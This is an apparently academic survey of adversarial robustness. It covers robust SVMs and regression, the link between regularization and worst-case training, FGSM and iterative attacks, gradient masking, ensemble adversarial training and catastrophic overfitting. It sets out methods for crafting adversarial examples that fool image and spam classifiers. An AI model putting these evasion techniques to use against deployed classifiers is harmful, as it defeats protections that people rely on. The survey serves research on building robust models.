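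Naive Bayes missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer did not tamper with them, and all 481 after the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that computes how likely it is that a spammer produced each message by altering another one. This filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 messages and the new filter missed 164.

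These figures hold for the spammer that the filter's designers predicted, who assumes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. The filter is a best reply to that one strategy. In min-max terms the defender moves second, so the filter has no guarantee against other attacks. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, the filter's performance ended up alternating between two levels. The retrained filter counted the words spammers had added as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped those words, and two rounds later the filter treated them as innocent again.

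Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, did solve a min-max problem. Their adversary sets up to $K$ features of each input to zero, as when a camera's pixels fail or a word disappears from spam. They used the hinge loss, $\max(1-m,0)$, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises by one for each unit the margin falls below that. The worst deletion removes the $K$ features with the largest contributions $y\,w_jx_j$ to the margin. In the example above, where the contributions are 2, $-1$ and 1, deleting the first feature cuts the margin from 2 to 0 and raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1.

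The inner maximum here can also be computed exactly, and its structure resembles Bertsimas and Sim's protection against any $\Gamma$ bad coefficients. Globerson and Roweis replaced the maximum with an equivalent minimization, which turned training into a convex quadratic program that standard solvers can handle. The program has on the order of $nd$ variables for $n$ examples with $d$ features, compared with $n+d$ for the usual classifier, so it was practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features. A weaker adversary, which must delete the same $K$ features from every example, was harder to handle. Its choice no longer splits into one small problem per example, and they found no efficient way to compute it.

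They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, training on 50 images per digit and deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. As more pixels were deleted, its errors rose more slowly than those of a standard classifier of the same kind. On one public spam collection, the method did better even with nothing deleted. Because the test deletions were random, the results are stronger evidence of robustness to failing sensors than to a deliberate attacker. When 50 random pixels were deleted from test images of the digits 4 and 7, training against about 25 worst-case deletions worked best.

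### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

A support vector machine (SVM) with a linear score minimizes the total hinge loss on the training set plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The usual explanation of the penalty is that it limits how complicated the classifier can be. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave a different one. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the two classes of training examples, the penalized problem has the same objective as a robust problem with no penalty:

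$$\max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max\!\big[1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b),\,0\big]=c\lVert w\rVert_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\!\big[1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b),\,0\big].$$

The adversary may divide a total budget $c$ among the training examples in any way. The proof resembles the one for least squares. A perturbation of size $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ raises the hinge loss of example $i$ by at most $\lVert\delta_i\rVert\lVert w\rVert_*$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\lVert w\rVert_*$. Because the classes overlap, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example is already on the sloped part of the hinge loss, so the adversary can reach the bound by putting the whole budget on it.

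Their theorem covers more sets than this one. They start from a set $\mathcal N_0$ of perturbations of a single example, which contains zero and for which the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ is finite and equal to the largest value of $-w^\top\delta$, whatever $w$ is. A set $\mathcal N$ of perturbations of the whole training set qualifies if it lies between two extremes:

- The smallest, $\mathcal N^-$, contains every list $(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$ in which one example gets a perturbation from $\mathcal N_0$ and all the others get zero.
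- The largest, $\mathcal N^+$, contains every list $(\alpha_1\delta_1,\dots,\alpha_n\delta_n)$ in which each $\delta_i$ is in $\mathcal N_0$ and the shares $\alpha_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Every $\mathcal N$ in this range gives the same penalty, $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal N_0}w^\top\delta$. If $\mathcal N_0$ is a ball of radius $c$, then $\mathcal N^+$ is the shared-budget set in the formula above. An adversary who may perturb only one example, by up to $c$, raises the worst-case loss by the same amount.

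Adversarial training uses a different set, in which each example has its own budget $\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss is then $\sum_i\max[1-m_i+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*,0]$, where $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$. Suppose $\lVert w\rVert_*=1$ and three examples have margins of $-0.5$, 0.5 and 3:

| Adversary's budget | Loss on each example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.0 |
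| 0.4 shared by all three | 1.9, 0.5, 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 for each | 1.9, 0.9, 0 | 2.8 |

The shared budget adds $0.4\lVert w\rVert_*$. The separate budgets add twice that, because two examples are close enough to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, for a perturbation to increase their loss. As the weights change during training, examples enter and leave this group and the multiplier on $\lVert w\rVert_*$ changes, so no fixed penalty reproduces the worst case for every $w$.

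Xu and colleagues regarded separate budgets as too conservative. The smallest separate-budget set that contains the shared-budget set lets the adversary perturb each of the $n$ examples by $c$, or $nc$ in total, which can make the penalty $n$ times too large. They used this to explain why a standard regularized classifier often outperforms a robust one with separate budgets under ordinary noise. The argument suits noise better than attackers, because an attacker can change every input sent to a deployed classifier by the full allowance.

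The theorem requires overlapping classes. If every margin exceeds $1+c\lVert w\rVert_*$, the adversary cannot increase the loss, but the penalty is still positive. With perturbations in the feature space, the theorem also holds for kernel SVMs, which map the inputs into a much larger feature space and fit a linear score there. With the Gaussian kernel, however, the mapped data are always separable, so the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the robust loss.

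Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain why SVMs work on new data. Suppose a training set and an equally large test set are drawn from the same distribution. As the sets grow, almost every test example can be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies within distance $c$. The test set is then nearly a copy of the training set in which each example has moved by at most $c$. The average test loss is therefore at most the average training loss plus $c\lVert w\rVert_2$, plus a term that vanishes with more data.

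The pairing needs a lot of data when there are many features, as a later bound makes concrete. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divided the space of possible examples into $K$ cells and supposed that the loss differs by at most $a$ between a training example and any other point in its cell. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-p$ the training loss and the expected loss differ by at most

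$$a+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 cells, 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1 and $p=0.05$, the second term is 0.37. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, which keeps the second term above 1 until there are about 14 billion examples. The bound gives no useful number for images with thousands of pixels. Xu and Mannor's more general, qualitative result is that a weaker form of this robustness is necessary and sufficient for a learning algorithm's training loss to approach its loss on new data.

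### Exact equivalence in regression

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, showed when a robust regression problem is equivalent to a penalized one. Equivalence means that the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that depends only on $w$, for every residual vector and every $w$. They measured the residuals by an $\ell_p$ norm, $(\sum_i|z_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is the sum of absolute residuals for $p=1$, the Euclidean length for $p=2$ and the largest absolute residual for $p=\infty$. In the table, $q^*$ is the dual norm's exponent, defined by $1/q+1/q^*=1$.

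| Errors $\Delta$ allowed in the data matrix | Norm in the penalty | Exact equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_q$ norm of all the entries together is bounded | $\ell_{q^*}$ | Only if $p$ is 1, $q$ or $\infty$ |
| $\ell_q$ norm of the singular values is bounded | $\ell_2$ | Only if $p$ is 1, 2 or $\infty$ |
| $\ell_q$ norm of each row is bounded separately | $\ell_{q^*}$ | Only if $p$ is 1 or $\infty$ |
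| $\Delta w$ has $\ell_p$ norm at most $c\,h(w)$ for every $w$, for some norm $h$ | $h$ | Always |

Setting $p=q=2$ in the first row gives the robust least squares result. The last row shows how to get any norm as a penalty by defining the allowed errors to match it.

The third row describes adversarial training, since each row of the data matrix is one example. With the sum of absolute residuals, each example adds $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ to the loss whatever its residual, so the total penalty is $n\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. With the largest residual, only one example counts, so the penalty is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. With least squares, the increase depends on how the residuals are spread, so a penalty that depends only on $w$ can't reproduce it. If each example in the earlier pair has its own budget of 1, the residuals 3 and 4 become 4 and 5, with length 6.40. Residuals of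 5 and 0 start with the same length as 3 and 4 but become 6 and 1, with length 6.08.

The gap between the robust and penalized problems can be large. When the adversary may shift every entry of the data matrix by up to $\varepsilon$, the best worst-case loss lies between the optimal values of two penalized problems, with penalties $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ and $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. With $n = 442$ examples, the second penalty is about 21 times the first. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also showed that, where exact equivalence fails, there may be no penalty size for which a solution of the robust problem also solves the penalized problem.

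### Adversarial training in linear regression

Least squares with a separate budget for each example therefore falls outside the exact cases, and it needed its own analysis. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, began one, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extended it. They started from a formula that earlier papers had found in various forms:

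$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(y_i-w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|z_i|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2.$$

The adversary can move each prediction by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ in either direction, and it moves the prediction away from the target. The 2023 paper proves more generally that, under a mild continuity condition, the worst case is always at one of the two ends of this range for any convex loss that depends on $x$ only through $w^\top x$. The hinge and logistic formulas are special cases.

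Multiplying out the square shows how this objective differs from older methods:

$$\frac1n\sum_i z_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|z_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2.$$

Ridge regression adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ to the average squared residual, and Lasso adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In both, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training adds a term like ridge's and another that multiplies the size of the weights by the average absolute residual.

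When there are more weights than examples, many choices of $w$ fit the training data perfectly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest norm. Ridge regression approaches it only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training, because of the middle term, reaches it exactly for every budget up to a positive threshold, provided that the rows of $X$ are linearly independent. The norm being minimized is the dual of the one that bounds the perturbation, so $\ell_\infty$ training gives the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

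A single training example shows why. Let $x$ have length 1, let $y=1$, and write $w=\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the worst-case residual is

$$(1-\alpha)+\varepsilon\alpha.$$

Raising $\alpha$ lowers this whenever $\varepsilon<1$, so the minimum is at $\alpha=1$, a perfect fit. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the minimum jumps to $\alpha=0$, and the prediction no longer depends on the input. Ridge regression instead gives $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly as $\lambda$ grows. For larger datasets the threshold is $1/(n\lVert\hat\alpha\rVert_\infty)$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the vector that maximizes $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\lVert X^\top\alpha\rVert\le1$. With one example this equals 1, matching the threshold above.

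They confirmed the jump on artificial data with 60 examples and 200 features, where the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted budget. A small adversarial budget therefore doesn't stop such a model from fitting noise in the targets. (The theorem is about the minimizer. Which solution gradient descent approaches on a linear model is a separate question.)

With fewer weights than examples, adversarial training can have the same solutions as Lasso or ridge regression. Suppose that all targets are positive, that each feature averages zero over the training set, and that the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then nonnegative, and the average residual equals the average target for all such $w$, so the middle term becomes a constant times $\lVert w\rVert_*$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the solution is then also a Lasso solution for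 some $\lambda$, although there is no formula for converting $\varepsilon$ into $\lambda$. A similar argument links training under an $\ell_2$ budget to ridge regression.

The diabetes data that statisticians often use to illustrate Lasso meet the conditions on the targets and the features. They record ten variables for 442 patients: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. The target measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Ribeiro and colleagues traced the ten weights as the budget grew. Under $\ell_\infty$ training the weights reached zero one after another, and the curves were almost indistinguishable from Lasso's. Under $\ell_2$ training the curves looked like ridge regression's until the budget reached about 0.3, where all ten weights dropped to zero at once, whereas ridge weights only shrink toward zero.

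Square-root Lasso minimizes the length of the residual vector, instead of its square, plus an $\ell_1$ penalty. This is also a robust problem, in which the adversary has a budget for each column of the data matrix. In the diabetes data, that adversary may distort each measurement, such as blood pressure, by a limited total amount across all patients. In adversarial training the budget applies to each row, so the adversary may distort each patient's record by a limited amount.

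The two methods share a practical advantage over Lasso. The right $\lambda$ for Lasso is proportional to the noise in the targets, which the statistician usually doesn't know. In adversarial training, the average residual in the middle term grows with the noise, so the right $\varepsilon$ stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes, adversarial training with $\varepsilon$ set from their theory did about as well as Lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

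### Why small weights help, and where the explanation stops

In their course *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe note that a good fit with small weights is less sensitive to errors in the data than a good fit with large ones. The dual norm of the weights measures this sensitivity exactly. Suppose two features are identical in the training data. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(101,-100)$ then make the same predictions on every training example. If each feature of a new input may be off by 0.01, the first two predictions change by at most 0.01 and the third by as much as 2.01. A penalty on the weights rules out the third choice, even though its training error is the same.

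Each penalty protects only against the errors that match it. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ have the same $\ell_1$ norm, so they are equally robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. But if Globerson and Roweis's adversary deletes the first feature, the first model loses its whole score and the second loses half. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm can become more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks as features are added, and their bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features.

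Most of this fails for a deep network, for several reasons.

- **Large weights don't imply high sensitivity.** A network that computes $100\max(x,0)-100\max(x,0)$ has large weights, but its output is always zero. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper limit on sensitivity, which may be far too high.
- **The slope changes with the input.** Near a given $x$, the gradient of the score plays the role of $w$, and this approximation leads to gradient penalties for neural networks. It works only if the score is nearly linear across the threat set. For example, the score $2-0.1\delta-8\delta^2$ has a slope of $-0.1$ at $\delta=0$, so the linear formula predicts a fall of 0.05 for a budget of 0.5. The true fall is 2.05, enough to change the answer.
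- **The features move during training.** The exact results extend to models that apply a fixed transformation to the input and then fit a linear score, such as kernel SVMs. The perturbations in those results act on the transformed features. Xu and colleagues showed that, for a continuous kernel and bounded inputs, small input changes produce small feature changes, so robustness in the feature space carries over to the input. In a deep network, training changes the transformation itself, and with it the size of the feature change that a given input perturbation causes.

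## Adversarial examples as extra training data, 2013 to 2017

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so the researchers who first trained networks against adversarial examples started from an attack. They ran it on training images, added the altered images to the training data, and checked whether the network improved. All the results from these years are now outdated, since later researchers replaced both the networks and the attacks. Some of the robustness figures also turned out to be high because the attack was weak.

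### Searching for the smallest change

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to disguise malicious PDF files from support vector machines and neural networks, and suggested adding such files to the training set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny changes to an image could make a deep network give almost any answer, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

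Their search fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change that produced it:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that the network labels } x+\delta \text{ as } l \text{ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.}$$

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label $l$, whereas the min-max objective fixes a limit on the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. The requirement that the network output $l$, like the zero-one loss, gives a gradient method no direction to move in. They therefore minimized $c\lVert\delta\rVert+L(\theta,x+\delta,l)$, where the loss treats $l$ as the correct label and the constant $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts. They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and searched for a suitable $c$.

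The search succeeded on every image tested. On a small network for handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial examples made for one network, enlarged to a change of 0.1 per pixel, also fooled a network trained on entirely different images 43% of the time. Random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time.

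Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached an error below 1.2% on unaltered MNIST digits. The same network reached 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results.

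Their goal was better accuracy on ordinary images, and they did not report whether the retrained network resisted new attacks. The method was also slow, because every adversarial example needed its own constrained optimization and the examples went out of date as the network changed.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search for adversarial examples with a single gradient computation. The method came from their argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too nearly linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs.

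An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear score with weights $w$ by up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, this shift is $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs. With 784 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, it is 19.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only $0.25\times0.1\times\sqrt{784}=0.7$. Developers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so a similar effect could occur there.

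The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear around the input and takes the worst perturbation of that linear function:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g=\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
2. Replace every coordinate of $g$ with its sign.
3. Multiply by the budget and add the result to the input, giving $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.

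If $g=(0.3,-0.02,0.001)$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the perturbation is $(0.25,-0.25,0.25)$, and the loss rises by $0.25\times0.321\approx0.08$ under the linear approximation. The last coordinate contributes only $0.00025$ of this increase but still moves by the full $\varepsilon$.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, because the worst-case perturbation of a linear model has a closed form. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote out the resulting training objective, so their 2014 paper contains exact worst-case training for that model. Without this training, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon=0.25$. FGSM only approximates the worst case for a deep network, but at the same $\varepsilon$ it made a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average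 confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers have since disputed the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are more nonlinear along FGSM directions than along random ones. This is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the attack, which can succeed on a curved loss as long as the gradient at $x$ still points roughly toward higher loss.

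Because FGSM is cheap, the training program could recompute the adversarial examples at every step. The training loss was the average of the clean loss and the loss on the FGSM example:

$$\tfrac12L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12L\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big).$$

Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the layers from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Error on unaltered digits averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence was still 81.4% on the ones it misclassified. Training with random noise of the same size left error on FGSM examples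 at 86% to 90%. A penalty on the absolute weights of the first layer didn't work as a substitute, because even at a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of $\varepsilon$, the network got stuck with more than 5% training error.

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the procedure can be seen as "minimizing the worst case error" under an adversary. For a deep network this was an interpretation, because one gradient step may not find the worst case. FGSM examples computed on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the trained network itself. This suggested a problem, because an attacker who can compute the trained network's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't.

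### ImageNet and iterative attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, the program replaced 16 with adversarial versions computed from the current network. For a batch of $m$ images with $k$ adversarial ones, the loss was

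$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\Big),\qquad\lambda=0.3.$$

The adversarial half of the batch carried about 23% of the weight in the loss. The program drew a new perturbation budget for every image, up to 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. This narrow robustness was a warning sign, because a network that resisted every perturbation within radius 16 would also resist every perturbation within radius 8.

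The attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the label with the lowest predicted probability. The iterative attacks in the test were forms of projected gradient descent that moved each pixel by one brightness level per step. At a budget of 16, they took 20 steps. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Attack on the test images | Standard training | Training on one-step examples |
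|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely label, budget 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One step toward the least likely label, budget 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely label, budget 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely label, budget 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from the true label, budget 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network did almost as well against one-step attacks as on clean images. It did little better than the undefended network against iterative attacks, and sometimes worse. Training on one-step examples lowers the loss at a single perturbed point per image. The loss can stay high elsewhere in the ball, and an iterative attack can reach those places because it changes direction as the gradient changes. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy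 on clean images and did not make the network robust. They suspected that it needed much larger networks.

Kurakin and colleagues found another problem when they trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, which uses the true label. Accuracy was higher on FGSM images at a budget of 16 (87.0%) than on clean images (76.6%). They called this effect label leaking. The one-step perturbation is a simple function of the true label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They recommended using the network's own predicted label when testing with one-step attacks. In their experiments, the effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label, and also with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable.

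Their explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported the same effect even when the attack did not use the true label. After one-step training, the gradient at the clean image can point slightly away from the direction in which the loss rises, so the FGSM step lowers the loss.

Kurakin and colleagues found that 56% of the one-step FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% of the iterative least-likely-label examples. They concluded that a network trained on one-step examples had some indirect protection against attackers who can't see its parameters.

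### How a network can weaken its own training attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why one-step adversarial training could look successful. This training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the point a one-step attack picks. The network can lower that loss either by resisting all allowed perturbations or by bending the loss surface near the data so that the gradient points the wrong way and the attack picks a harmless perturbation.

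For example, suppose an input has one coordinate and the perturbation budget is 1. The loss falls steadily from 3 at $\delta=-1$ to 0.08 at $\delta=-0.05$, rises to 0.12 at $\delta=0.05$, and then falls to 0.05 at $\delta=1$. At $\delta=0$ the loss is 0.10 and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta=1$, where the loss is lower than on the clean input. The worst case is a loss of 3 at $\delta=-1$.

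Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The gradients near the images were larger than before, so the network hadn't simply become flat there. Examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, so it hadn't merely memorized what the attack produced.

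They tested the explanation with a new attack that first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction and then takes the gradient step from there. The random move is enough to leave the distorted region. The trained network's error was 26.6% under the usual one-step attack, 58.3% under an attack with two gradient steps and no random move, and 64.8% under the new attack. One-step examples computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused an error of 36.3%, so attackers without the trained network's parameters could do more damage than a one-step attacker who had them, contrary to what Kurakin and colleagues had expected.

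This kind of failure is called gradient masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), it is one of the most common reasons a defense looks effective until somebody breaks it. Biggio and colleagues encountered a milder form in 2013, when neural networks seemed to resist their attack better than support vector machines, but only because the gradient was close to zero at most of the malicious files.

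### Training on other models' examples

Training can distort a network's own gradients, but it doesn't affect examples computed on another, fixed network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed the adversarial half of each batch sometimes on the network being trained and sometimes on networks they had trained beforehand. The table gives ImageNet error rates at a perturbation budget of 16. The last column gives the error rate for the worst of 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training.

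| Training of Inception v3 | No attack | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst attack from other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step examples from itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| One-step examples from itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Attacks computed on other networks became less effective, and the one-step attack on the network itself became more effective. The second change was partly an improvement, because it meant that the gradients had become more informative. The one-step attack now reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost as much as on an undefended network. But an attacker who had the network's parameters and used the random move or several steps still did about as much damage as before. A larger network trained the same way placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition,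 where the attackers had no access to the defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues also warned against drawing strong conclusions from results on MNIST. Most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes nearly every change of up to 0.3. An ordinary network with this rounding step had at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack, similar to that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack cut the accuracy of both networks to 65%.

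### One-step training after 2017

Researchers later returned to one-step training because it takes little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. When the FGSM step started from the clean image, the network had 0% accuracy under a strong iterative attack. Starting from a random point in the ball raised accuracy to 44%, but doubling the step size to 16/255 brought it back to 0%. Wong et al. named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

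The random start doesn't always prevent it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported that, at a budget of 16/255, training with a random start gave 22% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 31% for training with ten attack steps. A random start shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. *SORA* (2026) lists other remedies, including more noise and step sizes that adapt to each image.

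The problem still occurs in 2026. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, even though the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust average of earlier weights to the weights after the collapse. Robustness fell by about 70%, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped, together with a modified training loss, prevented the collapse in every run.

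### What the early practice lacked

Goodfellow, Kurakin and their colleagues limited how far each pixel could move. But FGSM picks one corner of the allowed cube for each image, and the cube around an MNIST image has $2^{784}$ corners. Training did not require low loss anywhere else in the cube, so low loss at the chosen corner was evidence of robustness to that attack only.

A lower training loss didn't necessarily mean a more robust network, because training can lower the FGSM loss by making FGSM choose weak perturbations. That can't lower the robust risk, which uses the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations, regardless of the attack used in training.

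Researchers also had no agreed way to combine the results of different attacks. At a perturbation budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues' network correctly classified 73.9% of images under one attack and 1.5% under another. In the 2017 competition, the winning defense averaged 95.3% accuracy over the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. If the goal is accuracy against every perturbation in a stated set, each of these figures is an upper bound on that accuracy for the network tested, and the lowest figure for each network is the most informative.

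Mądry and colleagues complained that researchers using the earlier defenses could never be certain that an attack had found the "most adversarial" example. The min-max formula defines what an attack should search for, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty for deep networks. Under this formula, FGSM training is a rough approximation to the min-max problem that replaces the inner loss with a linear function.

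## The first min-max objectives for neural networks, 2015

Goodfellow and colleagues started from an attack and later described training against it as a worst-case problem. In November 2015, three groups instead started from the min-max objective for neural networks and then looked for a way to solve it. All three used the same approximation, which turns worst-case training into a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

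### One objective, written three times

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that nobody had given a theoretical reason why training on adversarial examples should produce a robust classifier. They proposed minimizing the sum, over the training set, of the worst loss within a norm ball around each example. This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the training set in place of the data distribution. Huang, Xu and colleagues also showed how to differentiate the worst-case loss, using a result related to Danskin's theorem.

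Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took the same objective from robust optimization and gave each training example its own uncertainty set. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, wrote the objective for a general $\ell_p$ ball.

None of these groups tried to solve the inner maximization exactly. Shaham and colleagues called it intractable in general, and Lyu and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the lack of convexity.

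### The first-order step

Their shared approximation replaces the loss near $x$ with its tangent. With $g=\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$,

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+g^\top\delta.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, so the dual-norm argument for linear models applies, with $g$ in the place of the weights. The largest value of $g^\top\delta$ over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_*$, and therefore

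$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\rVert_*.$$

The worst perturbation of the tangent depends on the ball. The table works it out for $g=(0.3,-0.4)$ and a budget of 0.1.

| Threat set | Maximizer | In the example | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $(0.1,-0.1)$ | 0.07 |
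| $\ell_2$ ball | $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | $(0.06,-0.08)$ | 0.05 |
| $\ell_1$ ball | the whole budget on the largest coordinate of $g$ | $(0,-0.1)$ | 0.04 |

The $\ell_\infty$ maximizer is the FGSM perturbation. The $\ell_1$ maximizer changes a single pixel, and Shaham and colleagues found MNIST digits that their network misclassified after such a change.

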